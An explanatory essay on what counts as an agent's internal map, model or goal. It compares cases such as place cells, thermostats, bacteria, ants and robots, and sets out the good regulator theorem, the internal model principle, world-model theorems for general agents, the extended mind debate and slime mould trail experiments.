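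Shea's account of use is stricter. He requires that something in the system respond to the relation between the representing parts, so that the relation affects later processing or behaviour. In his main example, place cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, although the cells are not laid out like a map. Before a rat runs along a path, some of its place cells fire in the order in which it will pass the places they represent. Suppose one sequence reaches the food after six cells and another after nine. If the rat compares the two and takes the shorter route, it is using the relations between the cells to learn about the relations between places.

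Recordings support the claim that the cells fire in this order, but Artiga only supposes that rats choose routes by comparing the lengths of the sequences. The experiment in which sleeping mice learned to value the place that one cell stood for showed that mice use individual cells as labels for places, as the cricket does with its cell. It does not settle whether rats compare sequence lengths.

### Whether detectors differ from maps

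Gładziejewski and Miłkowski claim that when an agent uses a correspondence between an internal structure and its environment, the correspondence helps cause the agent's success. They imagine an experiment in which someone distorts the relations between a rat's place cells after the rat has learned a maze. If the rat navigates by the correspondence, it should find rewards less often the more those relations are distorted.

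They argue that the map's structure alone can't explain the agent's success, though that might seem simpler, because the structure determines only what the agent does. The explanation must also include the map's match with the maze. If we alter robot B's plan to show the dock by the south wall, B drives south, but whether it gets charged depends on where the dock is. If we move the dock there too, B succeeds again. So nobody can predict success from the plan alone. They add that a closer match helps only up to a point, because a map of everything would be too slow to use.

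Morgan had already argued that detectors and structural representations are the same thing, because whatever meets the conditions for one meets the conditions for the other. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski illustrate the objection with a thermostat whose metal strip bends as the temperature changes. The strip's possible shapes have the same order as the temperatures, and the thermostat seems to depend on this match to control the furnace.

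They answer that the order of the shapes doesn't matter. We could alter the strip so that its shape at 33 degrees was closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34. As long as 33 degrees always produced that shape, and that shape always put the furnace in the right state, the room would stay as comfortable as before. If we rearranged the places on a map in this way, its user would get lost.

This reply is less decisive than it looks. In an ordinary thermostat, the strip controls the furnace by bending until it touches a contact, so the altered strip would also need a new switch that responded to each shape separately. If we may rebuild the part that reads the strip, we may also rebuild the part of robot B that reads its plan, and B could then navigate with a scrambled plan too.

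The two cases still differ in how much the rebuilt part would have to contain. The thermostat needs a list with one furnace setting for each temperature. For a warehouse with 20 places, robot B would need a list of routes for 380 combinations of start and destination, and different routes whenever someone blocked an aisle. With a single plan of the warehouse, the robot could work out all of these routes. The relations in a map therefore replace a much longer list than those in a thermostat, but on this argument the difference is one of degree.

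Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also distinguish detectors from maps by what controls behaviour. Someone who knows a city well may cross it by turning left at the church and right at the second crossing, so what she meets on the way determines each choice. A stranger with satellite navigation still has to look where she is going, but her choices depend on what happens in the device. Detectors work like the first case and maps like the second. The device is an external map, so the comparison applies to an agent with something similar inside it.

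### Representing what is absent

The fourth criterion is detached use. A map in the device, for example, can also be used to plan a trip before anyone sets out. Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, call a representation cued if it stands for something in the animal's present situation, and detached if it could be active when that thing is absent. A chicken that sees a dark shape overhead and takes it for a hawk has a cued representation. A cat waiting at a mouse hole also has one, because the mouse's presence prompted the representation even though the cat can't see the mouse. A rat has a detached representation when it represents the location of food while in another part of the maze.

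They connect detached representation with an idea that the psychologist Kenneth Craik published in 1943. An animal with a small-scale model of the world in its head could try out several actions on the model and carry out only the best, whereas an animal with only cued representations has to learn by trial and error. They add that the model has to be accurate, because a monkey that imagines a branch where there is none will soon die.

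Bees may get home by matching a remembered view to the present one. This method fails the fourth criterion because the insect cannot use the stored view to plan a flight without a present view to compare it with. Artiga argues that the method does satisfy Shea's requirement, because the difference between the two views stands for the distance to the goal and the insect acts on that difference.

A structure can also have a detached use without being a map. For example, the daily clocks inside living things can keep time for days without outside light. Morgan argues that plants have structural representations too, and concludes that such representations are not distinctively mental. An agent could therefore meet all these criteria without having a mind.

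### Being wrong

The fifth criterion is that the structure can be wrong. Robot A's receiver arguably does not meet it. When someone moves the transmitter to an empty corner, the receiver still measures the signal correctly, and only an observer who has decided that the signal stands for the dock can say the reading is mistaken.

Brinck and Gärdenfors hold that mistakes become possible when an animal adds information to what its senses supply. An animal that simply moves towards light adds nothing, so they say it has no representation. A chicken that categorises a dark shape as a hawk does add information, and may be wrong. They define a mistake as a categorisation that leads to behaviour that harms the animal. This definition isn't quite right, because a chicken could correctly recognise a hawk and be hit by a cart while running for cover.

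Anticipation offers a better account of error. Miłkowski argues elsewhere that a mechanism that anticipates something sets a condition that the world may or may not satisfy. In his paper with Gładziejewski, an inner model predicts what the agent's detectors will register, and the gap between the prediction and the actual reading measures the model's error. If robot B predicts that its charging contacts will close when it reaches the dock, and they don't, B has evidence that its plan is wrong even without an outside observer.

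The fifth criterion does not require the ability to notice errors. Wei Dai's imaginary robot, which keeps shooting at a hologram, has a model that is wrong, and the robot never detects the error. Anticipation matters because it gives a reason, independent of an observer's opinion, to call something an error.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the criteria to a thermostat, the bacterium *E. coli*, a desert ant and a rat.

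| | Responds reliably | Corresponds in structure | Agent uses the correspondence | Detached use | Can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat's strip | Yes, to temperature | Yes, to the order of temperatures | Disputed | No | Only by its owner's standard |
| Bacterium's receptors | Yes, to concentration | Yes, to change over time | Arguably | No | Doubtful |
| Ant's home vector | Yes, to its steps and the sky | Yes, to the nest's position relative to the ant | Yes | Partly | Yes |
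| Rat's place cells | Yes, to the rat's position | Yes, to the layout of many places | Probably | Probably | Yes |

The bacterium compares a recent concentration with an earlier one, and the difference affects how long it swims before it tumbles. By the reasoning that Artiga applies to remembered views, it uses a relation between two internal states to respond to a relation between two external conditions. But it does not meet the requirement of detached use, because the record of the earlier concentration has an effect only through this comparison and fades within seconds.

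Experimenters have in effect run the test for use on the ant's home vector, and it passes. When they put ants on stilts, the ants' steps no longer matched the distance travelled, and the ants ran past the nest. The ant's use of the vector is partly detached, since the vector stands for a nest the ant can't see. But as far as the experiments show, the ant uses it only from its current position, and nothing suggests that it could work out the way home from a place where it isn't.

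These results do not settle whether the bacterium represents anything. In *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, a commentary on a book by Gładziejewski, Miłkowski argues against Gładziejewski's claim that only structural representations are genuine. One can agree with Miłkowski and still deny that the bacterium has a map.

Artiga has a different doubt, suspecting that the requirements philosophers have added, such as detached use, explain why we call something a representation, while structural correspondence, which even the cricket's cell has, explains little. He also doubts that the features naturally occur together. The table and the daily clock example give him some support, since the ant and the clock have different combinations of them. But he is arguing against the claim that structural correspondence makes something a representation. The correspondence still matters in a map, which is useful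 only if the relations between its parts match those between places.

### Format or content

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that a representation counts as a model because of its content, or what it represents, rather than its structure. He takes this idea from recent work in artificial intelligence. The usual philosophical view is that models differ from other representations in their format, or how they carry information.

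In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* explains that a model-free agent learns only from direct experience, while a model-based agent also learns from experience that it simulates with a model of its environment. This distinction does not depend on the model's internal structure.

Robot B's plan of the warehouse could be a drawing or a list of statements such as "aisle 1 joins aisle 2". Both contain the same information, and B could use either to plan a route. Both are models if only content matters, but if format matters, the drawing clearly qualifies and the list may not.

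Someone who favours format could reply that a model doesn't have to look like its subject. Morgan quotes Craik's example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like a tide but works like one in certain respects. A list that B can plan with must also have parts that B can connect the way the aisles connect. This seems true, but it makes the idea of structure so broad that a test based on format would exclude little.

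The four cases also favour Butlin, at least for maps. The bacterium and the ant both seem to use a structural correspondence, but neither has a map, because a map has to represent how several places lie relative to one another. The bacterium's inner state represents whether conditions have improved, and the ant's represents where a single place lies. The five criteria help to show that an inner structure works as a representation for the agent, but we also have to ask what it represents.

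### A bacterium with three sensors

*Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment*, a post on AI safety, tries to identify systems that store goals and a model of the world, and actively search for actions that further the goals. A commenter replied with a good test case, an imaginary bacterium that has a thermostat, a light sensor and a salinity detector, each connected to some pattern of movement. The commenter suggested that one could say the bacterium has a three-dimensional map and appears to search over it.

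At any moment the bacterium's sensors give three readings, such as 22 degrees, 40 units of light and 1 per cent salt. An observer can plot these as a point on a graph with three axes and watch the point move as the bacterium swims. But the bacterium has no such graph, only the current readings.

Suppose we put the bacterium into two ponds, one that gets warmer towards the east and one that gets warmer towards the west. If it starts with the same three readings in both, its inner state is the same, although the ponds are laid out in opposite ways. A map of the first pond would be wrong in the second. More sensors would not change this, since a hundred of them would measure the water around the bacterium in more detail without recording what lies anywhere else.

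By the five criteria, this bacterium's three sensors are like three thermostats. Each sensor responds reliably, and its readings have the same order as the conditions it measures. As with the thermostat, it is disputable whether the cell uses that order. Without its sensors, the cell would have no information to act on, so there is no detached use. If it compared readings over time, as *E. coli* does, it would also have a record of whether conditions had recently improved, but still no record of the pond.

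The bacterium may well be searching, but it does so by swimming through the pond. Robot B can compare two routes on its plan before it moves. To do something similar, the bacterium would have to store a record of which conditions lie next to each other and use it to choose a direction before sensing what was there.

The connections between the sensors and the movements suit the pond well, but that is not enough to show that they contain a model of it, because a key suits a lock without representing it.

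### One map, any destination

Even if researchers had completely decoded a rat's map and found it fully accurate, they wouldn't know where the rat was going. Similarly, Robot B can use the same floor plan to drive to the dock, the exit or the drinks machine, or to stay as far from the dock as possible.

What a map leaves out may indicate its purpose. A map that shows only charging docks and the aisles between them was probably made for a task related to charging, but it would also suit a robot whose task was to avoid the docks.

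Even a representation of a single place doesn't make that place the agent's goal. An ant's home vector always gives the direction of the nest, but the ant maintains the vector throughout its outward journey, while it is walking away from the nest, and starts to follow it only once it has found food.

One possible addition to a map is a marked target, a state that picks out a place on the map as the one to reach. Researchers in effect added such a mark when they stimulated the reward pathway of sleeping mice. They made one place attractive, presumably without changing where the mice took it to be.

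The agent also needs a process that uses the mark to select actions. If robot B's plan contained a red pin that the route planner never read, the pin would not be a goal, just as the tree's rings are not a calendar. The process also determines what the mark means for the agent. On the grid numbered by distance from the goal, an agent that always moved to a higher number would use the same numbers to get away from the goal, and would end up in one of the two cells numbered 8.

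To plan a route, the agent must also know where it is on the map. Brinck and Gärdenfors compare this to keeping a dentist's appointment, for which you must know not only that Liz Taylor is due at noon on 1 April, but also that you are Liz Taylor and that today is 1 April. They think a rat can mark its present position in this way, but that this doesn't show it can imagine being somewhere else. Whether it can is a more open question now than it was in 1999, given the place-cell sequences that occur before a run.

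This combination resembles a definition of goal-directed behaviour that *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes from a reinforcement learning textbook. Under that definition, goal-directed behaviour is controlled by knowledge of the value of goals and knowledge of the relationship between actions and their consequences. The marked target supplies the first kind of knowledge, and the map and the agent's own position together supply much of the second.

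An agent with all of this represents its goal and acts on the representation, so it is explicitly goal-directed. An agent without it may still have a goal in some sense. A commenter on the same post describes an agent that gets through mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall, which works in any maze whose walls are all connected. This agent has no evident model and no marked exit, but the commenter still thought it at least somewhat goal-directed.

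## Whether successful control proves that there is an internal model

The agent that gets through mazes by keeping its right hand on the wall succeeds without any evident internal model. Several mathematical results seem to show that agents that are good enough at what they do must have one. If they did show this, an animal's or a robot's success would prove that it had an internal model, and nobody would have to look inside it for one. How much these results prove depends largely on what the mathematicians count as a model.

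### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), Conant and Ashby consider a regulator whose action, together with an event in some system, determines an outcome. They call the regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, meaning the outcome varies as little as possible.

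Suppose a regulator controls the temperature of a room in three equally likely kinds of weather. The table gives the temperature each action produces.

| | Heater | Nothing | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day | 20° | 10° | 5° |
| Mild day | 30° | 20° | 20° |
| Hot day | 40° | 30° | 20° |

If the regulator does nothing, the room is at 10, 20 and 30 degrees equally often, and the entropy is about 1.58 bits. If it runs the heater on cold days and the fan on hot days, the room is always at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero.

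The proof is short. Suppose that on cold days the regulator sometimes uses the heater and sometimes does nothing, leaving the room at 20 degrees or 10. It could make the temperature vary less by always choosing the action that leads to whichever temperature is more common overall, so it was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore choose at random only between actions that have the same result, such as doing nothing and using the fan on a mild day. It does equally well if it always uses the same one, so the simplest optimal regulator has exactly one action for each event. Its action is then a function of the event, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system. They conclude that regulating a system well requires modelling it, and that a brain must form models of its environment to be successful and efficient.

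Conant and Ashby's title claims more than their proof shows. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only some good regulators. A regulator that tosses a coin on mild days to decide whether to use the fan does just as well, but its action is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this and call such regulators unnecessarily complex. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, replies that a noisy regulator might take less work to build. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a regulator that kept the room at a steady 180 degrees would count as optimal.

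A more serious problem is that a function can discard almost all the information in its input. A regulator that uses the fan on both mild and hot days is optimal, but nobody could tell from its action which kind of day it was. Thobani imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest optimal regulator is a putter fixed at some arbitrary angle, such as 63 degrees. This angle is a constant function of the hole's position, but it clearly isn't a model of that position.

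In the proof, the regulator can also respond to the event itself, so it doesn't need to predict anything. A list with three entries, one for each kind of weather, satisfies the theorem.

### A controller that copies a disturbance

In the 1970s, control theorists developed a more exact version of the idea, called the internal model principle. Informally, a good controller contains a model of whatever produces the signals it has to deal with. The simplest example is a controller that cools a room full of computers:

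x′ = d − px − kz

z′ = x

Here x is how many degrees the room is above its target temperature, and x′ is how fast x is changing. The computers supply heat at the rate d. The term px accounts for the fact that a warmer room loses more heat through its walls. The cooler removes heat at the rate kz, where z is the running total of past errors. A component that keeps such a total is called an integrator.

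Let d be 2, p be 1.5 and k be 0.5. Without the cooler, the room settles where 2 − 1.5x = 0, which is 1.33 degrees too warm. Cooling in proportion to the present error would act like a larger p, so it would reduce the error but never remove it. With the integrator, z grows while the room is too warm. The room can settle only when x is 0, because otherwise z would still be changing. Then 2 − 0.5z = 0, so z is 4. If the computers start to produce heat at a rate of 3, the room warms for a while, z rises to 6, and the error disappears again.

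Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, proves a general result about such systems. He calls the source of the disturbance the "exosystem", or outside world. The theorem assumes that the whole system settles down, that the controller ends up with no error, that the outside world affects the controller only through errors, and that one could work out the state of the outside world from the controller's states. It follows that when there is no error, the controller's behaviour is a faithful copy of the outside world's. In the computer room, the copy is very simple, because the heat stays the same and, when there is no error, so does z.

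The copy has to suit the kind of disturbance. If the heat rises steadily by 0.1 an hour, a controller with only one integrator lets the room settle 0.2 degrees too warm. To remove this error, the controller needs a second integrator, which can keep the cooling rising at a steady rate even when there is no error.

We have fairly good reason to say that z represents the heat, because z settles at a different value for each level of heat and the cooling depends on z. If the thermometer sticks at the target temperature, z stays at 4 and the cooler keeps cancelling heat that the controller no longer senses. z can also be wrong, because if the heat rises to 3 while the thermometer is stuck, z is too low and the room ends up 0.67 degrees too warm.

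But z also depends on the state of the cooler. If the cooler wears out and k falls to 0.25, z settles at 8, as it would if the heat doubled and the cooler still worked well. An observer can work out the heat from z only if she knows the state of the cooler.

It is also hard to call z a model of how the heat behaves. The controller reproduces only one feature of that behavior, which is that the heat stays constant, and a brick on the floor stays constant too.

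### Adaptation in a bacterium

Roughly the same equations describe how *E. coli* adapts to a constant concentration of an attractive chemical. Here x is the difference between the receptors' activity and its usual level, d is the effect of the chemical on that activity, and z is the number of methyl groups on the receptors. That number keeps changing until the activity returns to its usual level, so it records the recent concentration much as the integrator records the heat.

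If the concentration keeps rising steadily, x does not return to zero, for the same reason that the computer room stays slightly too warm. This is a fault in the computer room, but the bacterium depends on it, because the lasting difference in activity lengthens its runs up the gradient. If a second integrator also cancelled steady rises, the cell would adapt to the gradient and stop following it.

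Adaptation is poor evidence that the bacterium has an internal model, because the methyl groups store only one recent sugar level and reproduce only one feature of the outside world, that a constant level stays constant. "Memory" is a more accurate term for this. The internal model principle explains what the cell needs to ignore a steady background, which is a different task from finding more sugar.

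### A spring and a rock

Thobani argues that the internal model principle, like the good regulator theorem, uses too permissive a definition of an internal model. One of his counterexamples is a bicycle with a suspension spring riding over ground that rises by less and less until it is level. The ground is the outside world, the spring is the controller, and regulation is perfect once the bicycle stays level. The spring has a different length for each height of the ground, so it mirrors the ground in the way the principle requires of an internal model.

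The length of a bicycle's suspension spring changes with the ground only because the ground is pushing on the spring. The spring does not use its length to predict the ground ahead, and if someone took it off the bicycle, it would soon hold no information about the ground.

A defender of the principle could also require that the outside world stop affecting the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of the others, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Either way, later waves have no effect on the rock. The rock also gives off radiation in a reliable pattern, which serves as a clock. From the rock's position and this clock together, we can work out the height of each wave.

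| | Even-numbered waves | Odd-numbered waves |
|---|---|---|
| Rock on the beach | High | Low |
| Rock on the seabed | Low | High |

We can sort the rock's states into two groups, those that occur when the waves are high and those that occur when they are low. The rock then alternates between the groups exactly as the waves alternate, so by the principle's definition it contains a model of the waves.

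Thobani thinks that even a person could not use the rock to predict the waves, because she would need an infinitely long list of the clock's states. This seems wrong for waves this regular, since she would only have to work out whether a wave's number was odd or even. But then she would be making the prediction, as the forester does with the tree's rings, and the rock would still not use its "model".

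Thobani proposes a stricter requirement. A model must make predictions that represent something in the system it models, and an agent must be able to use those predictions to succeed at a task. The model does not have to work in complete isolation from the system.

By this standard, the integrator is a borderline case. It carries its setting over from one moment to the next, and the setting will be right if the heat has not changed. One could call this a prediction, but the controller cannot make any others, such as how warm the room would get if the cooler were off for an hour.

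### Beliefs that an observer assigns

Virgo and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. They prove from very few assumptions that every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model, but the model depends partly on how an observer interprets the regulator.

The observer begins by choosing which combinations of the agent's state and the environment's state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a set of good combinations, R, that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. When the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

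ψ(x) = { y : (x, y) is in R }

For example, suppose a room warms by 1 degree a minute when a heater is on and cools by 1 degree a minute when it is off. Each minute, a thermostat turns the heater off if the room has reached 21 degrees, turns it on if the room has fallen to 19, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the room starts at 19 with the heater on, the temperature cycles through 19, 20, 21 and 20. The heater is on at 19 and the first 20, and off at 21 and the second 20. An observer can therefore say that the thermostat believes the room is at 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 when it is off.

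Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs assigned in this way always change as a reasonable person's would, except that the agent may forget things. Suppose that the heater is on, so the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20. A minute later, the room must be at 20 or 21. If the thermostat leaves the heater on, its sensor has not registered 21, so the room must be at 20. But the thermostat has only two states, so its belief goes back to "19 or 20", which is true but less precise than the evidence allows.

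The theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer has to assign it one unchanging belief, roughly that the door is somewhere acceptable and will stay there. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see little reason to take it seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who rules out suspects as evidence comes in. The beliefs an observer assigned to the detective would reflect what the detective really knows about the case.

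Thobani would presumably agree about the doorstop but would treat it as a reason to reject the definition. Virgo and colleagues keep the definition and say that models can be more or less trivial. They acknowledge that they have not fully worked out what makes a model non-trivial, and the bicycle example shows why this matters. An observer could say that the spring believes the ground is at a certain height, and this belief would change with the spring's length. If having a belief that changes in this way were enough to make a model non-trivial, the spring would have a non-trivial model.

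The theorem makes Dennett's intentional stance more precise, but it can't show that a regulator has a map or a goal of its own, because the observer chooses what counts as good and which beliefs to assign to it. The patterns that make an interpretation possible are real, but many interpretations may fit them.

### Competence at many goals

Each regulator discussed so far has one task. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many different goals. They define a world model as an approximation of the probability that each action will take the environment from any given state to any other. This definition is more demanding than the earlier ones, because an agent could use such a model to plan.

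They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities never change, and that there are at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and does not choose at random. A goal may be a sequence of steps or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this one succeeds at least 40 per cent of the time.

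Suppose that a door in the warehouse opens on 80 per cent of attempts, and an observer wants to find this out from robot B's choices. She gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then have the door open at most seven times in ten attempts, or turn right and then have it open more than seven times in ten. The robot can't influence the door, so it should choose whichever result is more likely. The observer then repeats the test with other numbers in place of seven.

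| Number in the goal | Chance of at most that many openings | Chance of more | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12% | 88% | Right |
| 7 | 32% | 68% | Right |
| 8 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 9 | 89% | 11% | Left |

The robot switches from right to left at eight, so the observer estimates that the door opens about eight times in ten. She only has to know the robot's first move for each goal. A robot with a δ of 0.5 might not switch until nine, which would make her estimate less accurate.

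Richens and colleagues prove that by asking such questions, an observer can estimate any transition probability P with an error that satisfies

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.8 and δ is 0.2, the error is at most 0.2 for goals of depth 11, 0.063 for depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets the condition for deep enough goals. The bound is less informative about rare events. If something happens 1 per cent of the time, the error at depth 101 can be up to 1.6 percentage points, so a competent agent might behave as if it never happened.

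They also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the extracted model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. It is encouraging that the error shrank even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's conditions.

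### Agents that escape the theorem

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in its next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how good it is. It would choose a door that opens 80 per cent of the time over one that opens 60 per cent, and would make the same choice if the figures were 30 and 20.

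The theorem also doesn't apply to agents with a single built-in task, such as the thermostat, robot A and the agent that follows the wall. The same is true of a bacterium, because nobody can give it a new goal, such as passing the same crumb of sugar ten times. These agents may still have models, but their success is no evidence that they do.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that an agent's choices reveal a world model even if it may choose at random, provided its δ is below one half. The limit is one half because the chances of the two results in each question add up to 100 per cent, so an agent that tosses a coin succeeds half the time. That is at least half as often as the best possible agent, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. Below the limit, the estimate is less accurate for agents that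 may choose at random than for agents that never do. For the door, with a δ of 0.2 and goals of depth 201, the maximum errors are 0.073 and 0.045 respectively.

Cifuentes also shows that simpler questions are enough if the agent does not choose at random. An optimal robot would rather bet that the door will open seven times in a row than that it will fail to open on the first attempt, but would rather bet on that failure than on eight openings in a row. These two choices show that the door opens between 79.6 and 81.2 per cent of the time.

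An agent that cannot fully observe its surroundings must still know the probabilities to be optimal at these goals, even if every place looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that when every place looks the same, the agent can do no better than wander at random after its first move, so it uses its knowledge only to choose which result to bet on. It may also achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concern what the agent observes instead of where it really is, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This may matter for animals, since one that responds only to a smell or some other marker of food could be closer to an agent with goals of this kind.

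### Whether the agent uses the recovered model

An agent's policy is the set of choices it would make in every situation and for every goal. Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan.

Suppose an engineer works out the best move for every goal and situation, and installs the answers on robot B as a long list. The robot meets the theorem's conditions, and an observer can recover the 80 per cent figure for the door from its choices, but the robot only looks up answers and never predicts anything. By Thobani's standard, the robot does not have a model, although the engineer used one to work out the answers.

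A defender could reply that no real agent works like this. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so the list would soon be too long to store. An agent that can handle all of these goals must therefore work out its answers from something shorter, and a model of the environment is the obvious candidate. This is a good reason to expect a very flexible agent to store a model, but it is an argument about memory and not part of the proof, which requires competence at only a small subset of the goals.

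The observer also has to know that the agent is competent. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that without this guarantee, the same policy can look competent under different models of the environment, so the observer cannot tell from the policy alone which model is true. If robot B switches at eight, the door may open 80 per cent of the time, or it may open half the time and the robot may be wrong about it. To check, the observer would have to compare the robot's success with the best possible success, which depends on how often the door opens, and that is what she was trying to find out. *World Models in Pieces* suggests concentrating on the transitions where agents are most likely to be nearly optimal, such as bottlenecks that many routes pass through.

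Richens and colleagues show that if the observer instead assumes that the robot's choices are consistent with its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is wrong about the door. This result is more interesting for someone studying an animal, because the procedure would reveal what the animal expects. But the result assumes that the animal has a model, so it can't be used to prove that there is one.

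Changing one fact about the environment could help distinguish a robot that uses a model from one that uses a list. An experimenter could jam the door permanently, let the robot discover this on its way to the dock, and then send it somewhere else. With a model, one correction would be enough for the robot to avoid the door on every later journey, whereas a list would need a new answer for each destination. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the probabilities never change.

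## Maps that lie outside the agent

Suppose a walker is asleep on a bench beside a paper map with a red cross over a lighthouse. Whether the cross is evidence that she is going to the lighthouse depends on where the map came from. She may have drawn the cross, or a friend may have drawn it for her, but a stranger may have left the map there before she sat down. In that case, the cross is evidence only of the stranger's plans, and weak evidence, since people also put crosses on places they want to avoid.

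To attribute the goal to the walker, we need to know whether the map affects where she goes. We could take it away and see whether she gets lost, or swap it for a copy with the cross over the harbour and see whether she goes there instead. Swapping the map is the better test, because she might also get lost without her glasses, which don't represent the lighthouse.

If she learned the route at breakfast and hasn't looked at the map since, neither change will have any effect. The paper map helped set her course, but an internal map, or perhaps just a memorised list of turns, guides her now.

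### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers think that an external record can be part of an agent's mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. The argument has four premises:

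1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Most beliefs are like this, stored in memory until someone needs them.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of its role, which is to be available when needed and to guide action.
3. The address in the notebook has the same role for Otto as the address in Inga's memory has for her.
4. Being outside the skin is not in itself a relevant difference.

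It follows that Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook.

Most objections are to the third premise. One is that until Otto looks, he believes only that the address is in the notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a pointless step. Otto uses the notebook for everything, so the same step would appear in every explanation of what he does. We also don't explain Inga's walk by citing her beliefs about her memory.

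They answer other objections by pointing out similar weaknesses in Inga's memory. Someone could steal Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read in the dark, but Inga can't recall addresses while she is asleep. In reply to the objection that Otto has to look at a page, they point out that the robot in the film *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed in front of it, and that these are still memories.

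Clark and Chalmers also imagine a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st Street. This is the same test as swapping the walker's map, and it shows that the notebook's contents affect where its owner goes.

Not every record qualifies. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last is necessary. The map on the bench may have none of these features. Clark and Chalmers would be much less likely to credit Otto with a standing belief if he had consulted a guidebook just once, and they decline to give a general answer on whether someone believes what is on a page in front of her that she hasn't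 read.

The argument is about Otto's belief, not his goal. His desire to see the exhibition is in his head, so the museum is his goal either way. Whether the notebook is part of his mind would matter more if it also contained his plans. Suppose he writes "Friday: museum" and forgets it. By Clark and Chalmers's reasoning, he may still have the goal on Thursday night. They even suggest that a waiter who remembers what someone likes to eat might hold one of that person's desires. A critic would say that Otto acquires the goal on Friday, when he reads the page. Both views predict the same journey, so we couldn't decide between them by watching what he does.

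### Being connected to a mind and being part of one

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring that an object is part of a mind from the fact that it interacts with one in the right way. They open the paper with a joke about this inference, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They argue that the inference is a fallacy, because nerves interact closely with the muscles they control without being part of those muscles.

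They think we first need a theory of what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process and involves non-derived content, which is content that doesn't depend on anyone assigning it. The words in Otto's notebook have meaning only by convention. They also argue that psychologists have found laws of human memory but are unlikely to find laws that cover brains together with every tool people use, from string to DVD players. They base this conclusion on the evidence so far and accept that later evidence could overturn it.

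In his reply to Adams and Aizawa, Clark (2006) points out that a single neuron in a monkey's visual cortex doesn't think either, but is still part of a monkey that does. The notebook therefore need not be cognitive by itself. The conditions about access and trust were meant to decide whether it is part of a larger cognitive system or only something the system uses. Clark addresses the question of content by imagining Martians whose brains store exact pictures of pages they have seen, which they can read later. The pictures contain only conventional writing, yet we would count them as part of the Martians' memory.

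The neuron is a good answer to the joke about the pencil, but it doesn't show that the conditions are the right ones. A wristwatch meets them, since it is always available, easy to read and automatically trusted, and most people would still call it a tool. We don't have to settle this to attribute a goal, because it is enough to show that the agent uses the external map. Adams and Aizawa can agree that Otto uses the notebook to get to the museum.

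### A slime mould's trail

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no brain. It is large enough to see, and it crawls towards food by pumping fluid through its body, leaving a layer of transparent slime behind. In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial “memory” to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) tested whether it uses this trail to find its way.

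In the first experiment, slime moulds chose between two arms of a Y-shaped maze, with the same food at the end of each. When slime covered one arm, 39 of 40 chose the other. When it covered both, they showed no preference but still reached the food, so they avoid slime only if they have an alternative. The slime came from another culture of the same laboratory stock, which suggests that slime moulds avoid such trails in general, not just their own.

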